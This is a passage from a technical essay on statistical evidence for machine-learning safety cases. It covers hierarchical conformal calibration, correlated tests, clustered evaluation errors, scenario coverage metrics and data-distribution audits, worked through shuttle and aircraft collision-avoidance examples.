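Sometimes the claim is about single frames, and keeping one score per drive would discard useful data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines a weaker condition for grouped data, called hierarchical exchangeability. The groups must be exchangeable with each other, and so must the cases within each group. The paper's example is a study that samples classrooms, then several children in each, to predict the test score of a child in a new classroom.

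Under this condition, ordinary split conformal prediction on the pooled cases loses its guarantee. Lee and colleagues restore it by changing the weights. For K calibration drives, the method is as follows:

1. Fix the score using other drives.
2. Give each calibration drive a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its frames.
3. Give the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinite score, which stands for the new drive.
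4. Add up the weights from the smallest score upwards, and take as the threshold the score at which the total reaches 1 − alpha.

With 100 drives of 100 frames each and alpha = 0.01, the grouped method sets the threshold at the 9,999th smallest of the 10,000 scores. An engineer who treated the frames as exchangeable would use the 9,901st, which the grouped method guarantees only about 98% coverage for. With 1,000 drives of ten frames each, the grouped method would use the 9,910th score, so spreading the same number of frames over more drives makes the threshold much less conservative. At alpha = 0.01, the method needs at least 99 drives, however many frames each one contains.

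The threshold is guaranteed to cover a randomly chosen frame from a new drive with probability at least 1 − alpha. This probability is an average over drives, so a particular drive in low sun may have far more misses. The average also counts every drive equally, whatever its length. Suppose half the drives last 10 minutes, with 0.2% of frames missed, and the other half last 50 minutes, with 1.4% missed. A random frame from a random drive is a miss 0.8% of the time, which meets a 1% target. But the long drives supply five-sixths of all frames, so the threshold misses 1.2% of frames across the fleet.

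Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) earlier compared several methods for a new group in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. The simplest is to draw one case at random from each group and apply ordinary conformal prediction to those cases. This keeps the full 1 − alpha guarantee but makes the prediction depend on which cases are drawn. In a simulation with 100 groups of 100 cases, the lower end of a 90% prediction interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7 across repeated draws from the same data.

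Averaging the results of many draws gives a more stable answer but weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2 × alpha, or 98% for a 1% target, although coverage in the simulations stayed close to 1 − alpha. Dunn and colleagues also tried averaging the distributions of the groups. This gave the smallest prediction sets, but its guarantee holds only as the number of groups grows without limit, and coverage fell short in simulations with up to about 35 groups. Lee and colleagues use a similar method but add a weight for the new group, which makes the guarantee hold for any number of groups.

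Dunn and colleagues treat a new case from a known group as a separate problem, for which an engineer can calibrate on that group's data alone. The distinction matters for the shuttle because it meets many of the same commuters every day. A log of those encounters may predict next week's encounters with the same commuters quite well but predict encounters with new students in September poorly.

### Doubt about independence

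An assessor may think the chosen runs are independent but not be certain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study how much a small doubt about independence matters when software passes every test. Their model has two unknowns: the overall probability of failure, x, and the probability that one failure directly follows another, λ. Tests are independent if λ equals x and positively correlated if λ is larger. In the extreme case where λ is 1, every later test repeats the first result. Software that fails with probability 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, so extra tests provide no information.

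In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao start from a few prior beliefs stated by an assessor, such as a 5% probability that the tests are positively correlated. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. For 100,000 tests without a failure, the 99% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.000047, or about 1 in 21,000, if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. The limit rises to 0.1, or 1 in 10, if the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%.

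Passing more tests can even reduce confidence. In this example, the developers aim for a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. Software that exactly meets this target has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, but only about a 0.005% chance of passing a million. Bad software with perfectly correlated results is just as likely to pass a million tests as 100,000. A longer run of passes therefore makes it more likely that the tests were all easy or that the test equipment missed failures.

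The result is less severe if the software might have no faults at all, since faultless software passes any number of tests. With 70% prior confidence in faultless software and 5% in positive correlation, confidence levels off at about 93%. But Salako and Zhao do not expect faultless software in autonomous vehicles that rely on machine learning. For such vehicles, a few failures can help the argument, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation, but each failure greatly increases the testing needed.

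These are worst-case figures, calculated by placing all of the assessor's doubt on the most damaging possibility. Evidence that rules it out can therefore be more useful than another 100,000 tests. An engineer could plant known faults to check that the test equipment detects them, or show that the tests covered varied conditions. A calibration set has an advantage because about 1% of its scores exceed the threshold, and the engineer can check whether those cases come from many drives or only a few.

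### Clustered errors in language model evaluation

The same mistake is common in tests of language models. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Evaluators also ask a model the same question several times, because its answers vary. The remedy in both situations is to calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation among answers that share a passage or question. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is a standard reference for this method.

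*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. Tripling the standard error multiplies the variance by nine, so a test with 9,000 answers would be as informative as one with 1,000 independent answers. With 20 questions per passage, a correlation of 0.42 is enough to cause this ninefold increase.

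Clustered standard errors correct the uncertainty of an average score, but they do not give a coverage bound for a new passage or user. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) treats each question as one case, however many times the model answers it. The method asks the model each question, say, ten times, groups matching answers and ranks the groups by size. The question's score is the rank of the group containing the correct answer. A person then checks the top answer for 50 to 100 questions. The model's reliability level is the number of correct top answers divided by n + 1, where n is the number of questions checked.

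In Mouzouni's experiments, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on a set of grade-school mathematics questions. With 50 checked questions, no model could score above 50/51, or about 98%. Although the paper's title refers to agents, the experiments used single questions and answers, so the figure applies to a single question. If the model answers each question correctly with probability 94.6%, independently, about 24% of five-question sessions contain at least one wrong answer. A claim about sessions would need calibration on whole sessions, each scored by its worst turn or its final outcome. If the assistant keeps memory across sessions, the exchangeable unit may have to be the user.

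### Cities, sensor batches and model versions

Runs also belong to larger groups. Drives in one city share road markings and local driving habits, and cameras from one production batch may share a defect. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Suppose a company records 1,000 drives in each of ten cities, and the correlation between failures on two drives in the same city is only 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02, or about 21, so the 10,000 drives give about as much information about the failure rate as 477 independent drives.

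If the claim is about a new city, each city is one group. At alpha = 0.01, the method of Lee and colleagues would need at least 99 cities, and the new city would have to be exchangeable with them. Companies usually choose where to launch and often start with easier places, so exchangeability would be hard to defend even with enough cities. The company can instead limit the safety case to named cities, calibrate in each one, and make no claim about another city until it has data from there.

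Model versions cannot serve as groups, because developers change each one deliberately, so a new version is not a random draw. Sensor batches are more like random draws, but a fleet may have only three or four. Engineers could test cameras from every batch on the same scenes and set a separate threshold for any batch whose errors differ.

### Evidence for a choice of unit

The safety case should first state which event causes harm and over what period, since this rules out units that are too small for the claim. It should then list everything two cases could share, including weather, people, equipment, software state and stored memory. The sampling record should show how the engineer chose the drives or users, and that no drive has frames in both the training data and the calibration set.

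An engineer can then use measurements to test whether a smaller unit would be acceptable. They could plot the correlation between errors against the time between frames and keep only frames far enough apart for their errors to be uncorrelated. This would work for errors caused by a passing shadow but not for those caused by a dirty lens, which affects the whole drive.

Comparing miss rates between drives is another check. If misses were independent and occurred in 1% of frames, then among 200 drives of 100 frames each, fewer than one drive on average would have five or more misses. Finding 15 such drives would show that frames are too small a unit. The overall miss rate is much less informative because it can be close to 1% even when nearly all the misses come from a few drives.

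The engineer should repeat the comparison across days, routes and users, and move to a larger unit wherever the differences exceed what chance would produce. With few groups, finding no difference is weak evidence that the groups are alike; for example, three sensor batches with similar errors cannot show that a fourth will be like them.

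## What scenario coverage shows about frequencies

Once engineers have settled what counts as one case, they can count the cases they hold for each set of conditions in the ODD. Scenario coverage is the share of these sets of conditions that have at least a stated number of cases, so "coverage" has a different meaning here than in "coverage bound". A data set can reach 100% with conditions in almost any proportions, so a high score is good evidence of completeness but poor evidence of representativeness.

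### Dividing the domain into cells

The most direct method splits the range of each ODD parameter into bins and checks that every combination of bins, called a cell, contains data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend. It splits the relative altitude of the other aircraft into 100 bins, the vertical speed of each aircraft into 32, and the time until the two are closest into 60. These four parameters alone give about 6.1 million cells, three times the 1.97 million records in the database.

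They therefore remove cells that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, which shrinks the space by about 60%. One record covers a cell, and coverage is sufficient only when every remaining cell is covered. The analysis lists any empty cells, and engineers simulate new encounters to fill them.

Stefani and colleagues call this standard "likelihood-agnostic". A cell that aircraft enter every day counts the same as one they enter once in ten years. Engineers may drop cells of negligible probability if the certification authority agrees, but they need to know the frequencies already to identify those cells. A covered cell can still be unsafe, because a test can enter a cell without triggering the fault in it.

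### Pairs and larger combinations

Each added parameter multiplies the number of cells. Combinatorial coverage keeps the number manageable by counting combinations of only a few parameters at a time. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), justifies this with studies of software bugs in which one or two parameters caused most failures and progressively fewer failures involved three or more.

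In one example, four parameters have two values each. Each of the six pairs of parameters has four combinations of values, which makes 24 combinations. The example test set contains 19 of them, so its two-way coverage is 79%. The road-sign detector in AMLAS has six features with 1,728 full combinations but only 183 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen images can include all the pairs.

Large test sets can still miss two-way combinations, as Kuhn and colleagues found when they measured nearly 7,500 tests that engineers had written for a NASA spacecraft. At Bombardier Transportation, hand-written tests covered 78.6% of two-way combinations on average, 57% of three-way and 13% of six-way.

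A study of aircraft detection suggests that such gaps matter for machine learning too. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of satellite images from California, used to train models to detect whether an image contained an aeroplane. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* reports 21,151 images in the Southern California set and 10,849 in the Northern one. A model trained on the Southern set lost accuracy on the Northern images, but a model trained on the smaller Northern set lost none on the Southern images.

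The sets' coverage fits this result, although their sizes would suggest the opposite. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, report that the Northern images covered 93% of the possible contexts and the Southern images 83%. The Northern set also contained 98% of the combinations in the Southern set, while the Southern set contained only 88% of those in the Northern set.

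This comparison covers only one pair of data sets and explains only the direction of the loss. The 12% of Northern combinations missing from the Southern set might account for 1% of Northern images or for half of them, because the measure counts each combination once. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore developed measures of how often each combination occurs. They point out that one occurrence of a combination can expose a deterministic software fault but may not be enough to influence what a model learns. In their pilot study on a public data set, uneven frequencies in the training data sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding data did not always help. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly argues that methods combining structural and combinatorial coverage ignore the statistical nature of AI inference.

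### Coverage of a driving database

For automated driving, engineers often sort recorded traffic into categories such as "cut-in" and attach tags such as "truck" or "changing lane left". de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, measure how well a database covers every pairing of a category with a tag. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, their score is

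Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

summed over all tags and categories. The engineer chooses n, the number of examples wanted for each pairing. Examples beyond n add nothing to the score.

They tested this on highD, a public set of drone recordings from six sites on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the vehicle under test and extracted 237,497 scenarios in ten categories, with 18 tags. At n = 10 the score was 100%. Yet the database held 102,308 scenarios of following a car at steady speed but only 819 of merging into an occupied lane, and the rarest pairing had 12 examples.

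An engineer could cut every category to 819 scenarios, keeping ten with each tag, and the score would still be 100%. Merging would then make up 10% of the database instead of 0.3%. A threshold calibrated on the reduced database could differ greatly from one calibrated on the original, and the score would not help in choosing between them.

De Gelder and colleagues also check whether the categories cover everything in the recordings. About 75% of recorded moments fell within at least one scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions, and adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. The check helps find gaps in a catalogue, but a catalogue with broad categories can pass it too easily. De Gelder and colleagues note that "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would together cover every moment of any drive.

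### Full coverage and a doubled failure rate

Suppose a developer calibrates a component at alpha = 0.1 on four classes of encounter, with the same number of cases in each. A failure is a case whose true outcome lies outside the prediction set.

| Class | Share of calibration cases | Failure rate | Share of deployment cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 3% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 6% | 10% |
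| D | 25% | 30% | 70% |

On the calibration mix, the failure rate is (1 + 3 + 6 + 30)/4, or 10%, which is within the bound. In deployment it is 0.1 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% + 0.1 × 6% + 0.7 × 30%, or 22%. Calibration covered every class, and only the class proportions changed in deployment. Even with a million calibration cases per class, the deployment failure rate would still be 22%. Other mixes of the same four classes could give any rate from 1% to 30%.

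Improving coverage can even widen the mismatch. When engineers find an empty cell, they collect or simulate cases to fill it, so rare conditions end up more common in the data than in service. Before calibrating, they need to know which cases they added deliberately so they can exclude or weight them. *Coverage-Driven Verification* checks the distribution of the data separately from its coverage.

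### What coverage can contribute

A coverage check can still show whether the calibration set lacks a class altogether, which frequency data cannot. Reweighting cannot make up for such a gap, and the check finds it before anyone computes a threshold. It can also show which data to add. Lanus, Lee and Freeman report that retraining on a few images chosen to fill missing combinations gave higher accuracy than retraining on the same number chosen at random.

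Once every class has cases, the developer can use separate data on class frequencies to reweight them. Each case from class D gets a weight of 70/25, or 2.8, and each case from the other classes gets 0.4. The weighted failure rate at the old threshold is then 22%, so the developer can see that the threshold is too low and raise it.

Frequency data are often much easier to collect than calibration data, because nobody has to establish the true outcome. For the shuttle, a camera is enough to count children, but measuring a forecast's error requires an accurate record of where each person went. If the four failure rates are known, a random sample of 1,000 deployment cases estimates the overall rate to within about 0.8 percentage points with 95% confidence. The sample has to come from deployment, and the weights need revising when the mix of cases changes.

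### Calibrating each class separately

The strongest remedy is to give each class its own threshold, so that the guarantee no longer depends on the mix of classes. This is called class-by-class calibration or Mondrian conformal prediction. If every class fails at most 10% of the time, any mixture of them also fails at most 10% of the time, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. In the example, class D would get a much higher threshold and class A a lower one. The cases within each class must still be exchangeable with the calibration cases for that class.

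Setting a separate threshold for each class takes a lot of data. At alpha = 0.001, each class needs at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the largest score in the class, so a single faulty measurement can determine it. To be 95% confident that a class's threshold fails on at most 0.1% of cases, the engineer needs about 3,000 independent cases of that class.

The highD database holds 237,497 scenarios, but only 819 of them involve merging. That is too few to set a separate threshold for merging at alpha = 0.001, which requires at least 999. At the same rate of merging, an engineer would have to record about 290,000 scenarios to collect that many.

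Combinatorial coverage suggests a compromise that needs fewer images. For the road signs, the engineer could calibrate a threshold for each of the 183 pairs of values and give every image the highest threshold among the pairs it contains. Each image contains 15 pairs, so it can be used to calibrate 15 thresholds. The minimum at alpha = 0.001 is about 16,000 images, because two of the features have four levels each, and each of their 16 pairs of values needs 999 images of its own. Calibrating all 1,728 full combinations would take more than 1.7 million. The compromise makes the prediction sets larger, and the bound can still fail if there is a change in how often three or more conditions occur together.

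The system must also recognise the class before it can choose a threshold. If the shuttle misclassifies a child as an adult, it uses the wrong circle. The engineer can avoid this by grouping the calibration cases according to the class the detector reports. But the "adult" group then includes some children, and their share may grow in term time.

No division into classes completely removes the effect of changes in the mix of scenarios within a class. Suppose that 10% of the merging scenarios in calibration involve a lorry. The threshold misses 5.5% of these and 0.5% of the others, so the failure rate for the class is 1%. If the share involving a lorry rises to 40%, the failure rate becomes 0.4 × 5.5% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or 2.5%. The engineer could split the class by vehicle type, but each new class needs its own calibration cases and may still mix scenarios with different failure rates.

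### Estimating what has never been seen

A coverage score can only count kinds of case that someone has listed. Two statistical methods estimate what a list leaves out.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 10,000 random encounters include 20 kinds that appear once, the estimate is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. The reasoning is close to the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. Under exchangeability, any of the 10,000 encounters is equally likely to have come last. The last encounter was of a new kind only if that kind appears once in the whole list, so the average chance of this is the average number of such kinds divided by 10,000. The chance for the next encounter is almost the same.

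Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use the coupon collector's problem instead. This is the question of how many random draws a collector needs to obtain every type of coupon at least once. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the recorded driving into scenario types and compute the share of each.
2. Add a hypothetical unseen type with a chosen probability, and scale the other shares down to make room.
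3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws by which a chosen share of the simulations, such as 99%, have finished.
5. If the recordings contain more scenarios than that and no new type has turned up, stop collecting.

In one invented highway example, the data set has 50,000 scenarios covering 45 known types. Checking for an unseen type of probability 0.0001 at the 99% level requires 46,561 scenarios, so Hauer and colleagues call the list of types complete down to that probability. Checking for a type of probability 0.00001 requires 512,982, so collection has to continue.

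They express the first result as 99% certainty that no such type exists, but it means that a type that common would have appeared with 99% probability. The result also limits the frequency of each unseen type, not their combined frequency. Suppose 1,000 types of encounter each have a probability of 0.00001, together making up 1% of traffic. On average, 50,000 random encounters would miss about 607 of these types, and about one in 165 further encounters would be of an unseen type. The Good–Turing estimate would reflect this, since about 303 types would appear exactly once and 303/50,000 is about 0.6%. For a coverage bound, the combined frequency is more useful because it can serve directly as the allowance for new types of case.

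Both answers depend on how finely the engineer divides the scenarios. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort highD traffic into 64, 128 or 253 categories and then applied the method of Hauer and colleagues. For an unseen category of probability 0.001 at the 95% level, they needed about 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their training set of 9,841 scenarios was therefore large enough for 64 categories but too small for 128 or 253.

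This result conflicts less than Roßberg and colleagues suggest with the earlier finding that the number of types does not matter. Hauer and colleagues found the number unimportant when the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the known ones, and in their one example with very rare known types, the requirement also rose sharply. Finer catalogues contain rarer types, and the rarest type largely determines how long collection takes.

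A more serious difficulty is that Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that keeping lane, changing left and changing right each made up about a third. In the highD counts of de Gelder and colleagues, the two categories in which the observed vehicle itself changes lane account for only about 1% of scenarios. The probabilities in the calculation, and any conclusion about unseen categories, therefore apply to the balanced data set and not to German motorways.

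Good–Turing is just as sensitive to how engineers collect the data. If they sought out and filmed a second example of each of the 20 kinds seen once, the estimate would fall from 0.2% to zero, even though the people in the precinct hadn't changed. Engineers who build a database to score well on coverage deliberately leave few kinds with a single example, so the estimate is least reliable for the databases with the highest coverage scores.

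Both methods need a random sample of operation, and the coupon-collector calculation also requires independent draws. Hauer and colleagues warn that further driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. A developer can use either method to estimate what a random sample of mountain driving missed. If the only data come from flat country, the developer would first have to show that the mountains produce the same kinds of scenario in the same proportions, which is the claim the estimate was meant to support. For the shuttle, the closest substitute for a random sample of operation before service begins is a trial on the route at randomly chosen hours, in both term time and the holidays. The trial can be much larger than the calibration set because the engineers only have to identify each kind of encounter, not measure its outcome.

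## Comparing the data with a prescribed distribution

A high scenario-coverage score is weak evidence about the proportions in a data set. Engineers can check these with a data-distribution audit, in which they choose a target distribution for each ODD parameter and measure how far the data depart from it. EASA's guidance provides for this kind of evidence of representativeness. The result depends as much on the target as on the data. If the audit checks each parameter separately, a calibration set can score perfectly and still produce a threshold that fails in service.

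### Three measures of departure

Suppose an engineer divides a parameter's range into k bins. The target gives bin i a probability pᵢ, and a share qᵢ of the n records falls in that bin. The chi-squared statistic is

χ² = n · Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ, summed over the k bins.

If the records are independent draws from the target, χ² is k − 1 on average. The usual test rejects the match when χ² is above a limit it would exceed by chance only 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, every bin should have an expected count of at least five.

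The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the target's share of cases in bin i and qᵢ is the data's share. It is zero for a perfect match and rises most steeply where the data largely lack cases that the target includes. A bin with no data would make the divergence infinite, so engineers give empty bins a small artificial share.

The form of Cramér's V suited to this comparison is √(χ²/n). Dividing by n removes the effect of sample size, so V measures the typical relative error in the bins' shares.

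In a log of 1,000 August encounters, the shuttle meets 50 children, but a term-time target of 30% implies 300. χ² is 250²/300 + 250²/700, or about 298, which is above the test's limit of 3.8 for two bins. The KL divergence is about 0.32 and V is about 0.55. With 100 encounters in the same proportions, χ² would fall to about 30, but the KL divergence and V would not change.

### The 2026 collision-avoidance study

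In August 2026, a team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied all three measures in *Coverage-Driven Verification*. The data came from earlier simulations of two collision-avoidance networks, one vertical (climb or descend) and one horizontal (turn). Each network had 1.97 million rows of data, each recording the state of an encounter at one moment. The team had not designed the simulations to be representative.

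The study ranks the possible sources of a target in this order:

1. representative real-world data
2. data from a representative reference simulation
3. a statistical assumption with a physical justification, such as a uniform or normal distribution
4. expert knowledge or existing standards

If none of these is available, the engineer marks the parameter as undefined and investigates further. For its demonstration, the team relied on expert judgement and engineering assumptions because better sources would have taken too long to obtain. It recorded its reasons. For example, it chose a normal distribution for the aircraft's own vertical rate because extreme rates are less common than moderate ones.

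| Network and parameter | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (Fail) | 0.1682 (Good) |
| Vertical: own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (Fail) | 0.2357 (Moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (Excellent) | 0.0013 (Excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (Excellent) | 0.0212 (Excellent) |
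| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (Fail) | 0.2782 (Moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (Fail) | 0.5563 (Fail) |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (Excellent) | 0.0202 (Excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (Excellent) | 0.0060 (Excellent) |

The chi-squared test is missing from the table because the team found it unusable. They tried it on the vertical network's time to closest approach, which is close to uniform by design, and it rejected the match at every number of bins because the file is so large. If the target puts 1% of records in each of 100 bins, and the data put 1.01% in half of them and 0.99% in the rest, then with a million independent records χ² would average about 199. The rejection threshold is about 123, so the test would nearly always reject. Yet the two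 distributions are only 0.005 apart in total variation, which could lower a coverage bound by at most half a percentage point.

The relative-altitude records occupy nearly 90% of the bins but do not match the target distribution. Most lie within 500 feet of the aircraft's own altitude, while the target spreads out to 2,800 feet above and below it. The KL divergence is therefore high. The rating based on Cramér's V is milder. The DLR team attributes this difference to the empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence.

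The published figures suggest a simpler reason, which is that the calculation of V also divided χ² by k − 1, or 99 here. The paper's printed formula omits this step, although its discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom. For small departures, the KL divergence is about half of χ²/n, which is half of V² under the printed formula. For distance to the other aircraft, half of 0.0212² is about 0.0002, but the reported divergence is 0.0236, roughly a hundred times larger. The extra division would account for this gap. Without it, V for relative altitude would be about 1.67, a clear "Fail", and the two measures would agree.

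The extra division makes V very lenient. With 100 bins and a uniform target, a data set with 99.5% of its records in one half of the range would score just under 0.1, which counts as "Excellent". Its KL divergence would be about 2, so using both measures would still reveal the imbalance.

### What the ratings mean for a coverage bound

The boundaries between ratings are conventions. A KL divergence below 0.05 is "Excellent" and one of 0.5 or more is a "Fail". The corresponding limits for V are 0.1 and 0.4, which the team adapted from a statistics handbook for the behavioural sciences. The team presents these limits as guidance and wants tighter ones for parameters that matter more to safety.

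Neither set of limits is based on how much loss of coverage is tolerable. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. An "Excellent" divergence just under 0.05 therefore allows a distance of up to 0.158, nearly 16 times a permitted miss rate (alpha) of 0.01. Even the best result in the table, 0.0002, allows a distance of up to 0.01, so the actual miss rate could be twice the permitted rate.

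These are worst cases. In a milder example, children make up 5% of the shuttle's log and 13% of the target, and the KL divergence is 0.048, still "Excellent". With the miss rates from August (0.5% for adults and 10.5% for children), the overall miss rate rises from 1% in the log to 1.8% in the target. An engineer who wants to support a coverage bound could compute the total variation distance or the largest ratio pᵢ/qᵢ from the same bin counts, since the allowances in a bounded-mismatch argument use those quantities directly.

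The DLR team's full criterion also requires every bin to contain at least one record before the ratings count. Relative altitude fails this requirement, so it fails the full criterion despite its "Good" rating. The requirement suits a file with millions of rows, but it can reject a small, perfectly representative sample. If the edges of the altitude range lie three standard deviations from the centre of a normal target distribution, a random sample of 1,000 records will leave a given outermost bin empty about three times in four.

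Seemingly minor settings can also change a rating. The DLR team assigns an empty bin a share of one in a million. With 100 bins and data that are uniform apart from one empty bin, the divergence is about 0.08, or "Good". With a share of one in a billion, it would be about 0.15, or "Moderate". EASA advises applicants to set requirements for choosing and verifying a technique before they choose one, so that they don't justify the choice afterwards. The team had a sound reason to abandon the chi-squared test, but in an approval project the applicant should fix the measure, the bins and the limits before seeing the results.

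### The earlier ForMuLA audit

The same test had caused trouble in a project with much less data. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023) describes a collaboration with Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment. The project studied a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. Its main subject was formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, but it also used statistics to assess data quality.

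According to *Coverage-Driven Verification*, the ForMuLA engineers compared the durations of individual flight regimes (such as climb or cruise) with normal distributions prescribed in the ODD. They relied mainly on the chi-squared test and also tried three others. Each test gave a pass or a fail at a fixed significance level. The engineers reported that a test could reject data that looked like a good match on a plot. Changing the significance level could reverse the result, but then they had to justify the new level. The data set was small, and bins with few or no expected records made the chi-squared test less reliable.

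A small data set also makes a pass less meaningful. Suppose the target for the shuttle is 10% children and the log has 50 encounters, two of them with children. The expected number is five, which just satisfies the rule of thumb. χ² is 2.0, below the limit of 3.8, so the log passes with fewer than half the expected number of encounters with children. A log of 500 encounters with the same proportions would fail.

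Stefani and colleagues report that ForMuLA's engineers assessed the data's completeness by plotting the combinations of mission pattern and operating environment and judging the result by eye. The engineers did not specify how finely to divide the ODD.

### Separate and joint distributions

Both audits compared each parameter with its own target, but a coverage bound depends on the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. Two data sets can match on every parameter and still differ in how often those combinations occur.

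Suppose the shuttle's ODD has two parameters, age group and light. In the calibration set, 20% of encounters are with children and 20% are in low sun, and the two are unrelated. In winter the proportions are the same, but the shuttle meets children only on their way to school, when the sun is low, and adults only later in the day.

| Encounter | Miss rate | Share in calibration | Share in deployment |
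|---|---|---|---|
| Child, low sun | 13% | 4% | 20% |
| Child, normal light | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| Adult, low sun | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| Adult, normal light | 0.25% | 64% | 80% |

The miss rate is 1% in calibration and 2.8% in deployment (0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 0.25%). Auditing each parameter separately would show no departure, with a KL divergence and a V of zero. But across the four combinations, the total variation distance is 0.32 and the KL divergence is 0.50, which is a "Fail".

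The collision-avoidance data have the same kind of structure. In the simulations, the aircraft begins to climb or descend only about 30 seconds before the closest approach, so its vertical rate depends strongly on the time remaining. If the vertical network's three parameters were unrelated, about 58% of all combinations could occur, judging by the shares of filled bins in the audit (0.8965 × 0.6435 × 1). Stefani and colleagues examined a file from the same series of simulations, using somewhat different ranges and bins, and found records for only 6,455 of 192,000 combinations (3.4%). The share fell to 2.6% when they removed physically irrelevant combinations, so these do not explain the gap.

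The DLR team excludes the joint distribution from its audit, and checking it with bins quickly becomes impossible. The horizontal network has four parameters with 100 bins each and one with 20, which makes two billion combinations. At five expected records per combination, a chi-squared test would need ten billion independent records.

Measures that don't use bins can avoid this problem. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier comparison of driving scenarios because it examined speeds and gaps between vehicles separately, which could miss a completely different correlation between the two. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one data set would have to move to match the other. Each point is a whole scenario, so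 the distance also reflects correlations. In their main test, 53 numbers describe how a leading vehicle brakes, and the comparison uses a held-out fifth of 1,150 recorded scenarios.

Their target comes from 63 hours of real driving, which puts it at the top of the DLR team's ranking. But the 20 drivers covered one prescribed route, mostly on motorways, so the target represents that route better than driving in general. A small Wasserstein distance also doesn't guarantee coverage. If 1% of the shuttle's encounters have errors just below the threshold, a tiny increase in those errors adds a percentage point to the miss rate.

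### Conditions outside the audit

An audit can only compare features that someone has listed. The collision-avoidance networks are a favourable case because their inputs are a few numbers, but the DLR team still left out one of them, the previous advisory, for simplicity. The vertical ODD also fixes the other aircraft's vertical rate at zero, because only one aircraft manoeuvred in the simulations. The data match that setting exactly, but the audit provides no evidence about encounters in which both aircraft climb or descend.

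For images, EASA warns that checking only parameters such as altitude or brightness might be too shallow, since nobody can codify every possible background. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a Collins Aerospace presentation, Cofer (2023) listed assessing completeness and representativeness as an open challenge. He recommended starting with networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, which excludes images. This would also keep the list of features to audit short.

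The audit does not compare outcomes either. In the simulations, the software carried out each advisory automatically. A human pilot might react several seconds late, and the aircraft could then end up much closer together, even though the figures for the state when the advisory appeared would be the same.

The rows are not independent, because each encounter produces a series of them. This particularly affects the time to closest approach. Rows recorded at a fixed rate during a steady approach are spread evenly over the remaining time, so a single encounter with enough rows could get an "Excellent" rating on that parameter, even though the rating does not measure how varied the encounters are.

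Then there is the target itself. By the triangle inequality, the total variation distances satisfy

d(data, deployment) ≤ d(data, target) + d(target, deployment).

An audit of the joint distribution would estimate the first term on the right. The second term depends on how well the target describes the service, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. The target for relative altitude may be a poor one. The DLR team acknowledges that realistic encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes, so the "Fail" partly reflects a target that was too broad. Adding records at large relative altitudes would improve the rating and could make the data less like real traffic.

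### The case for auditing anyway

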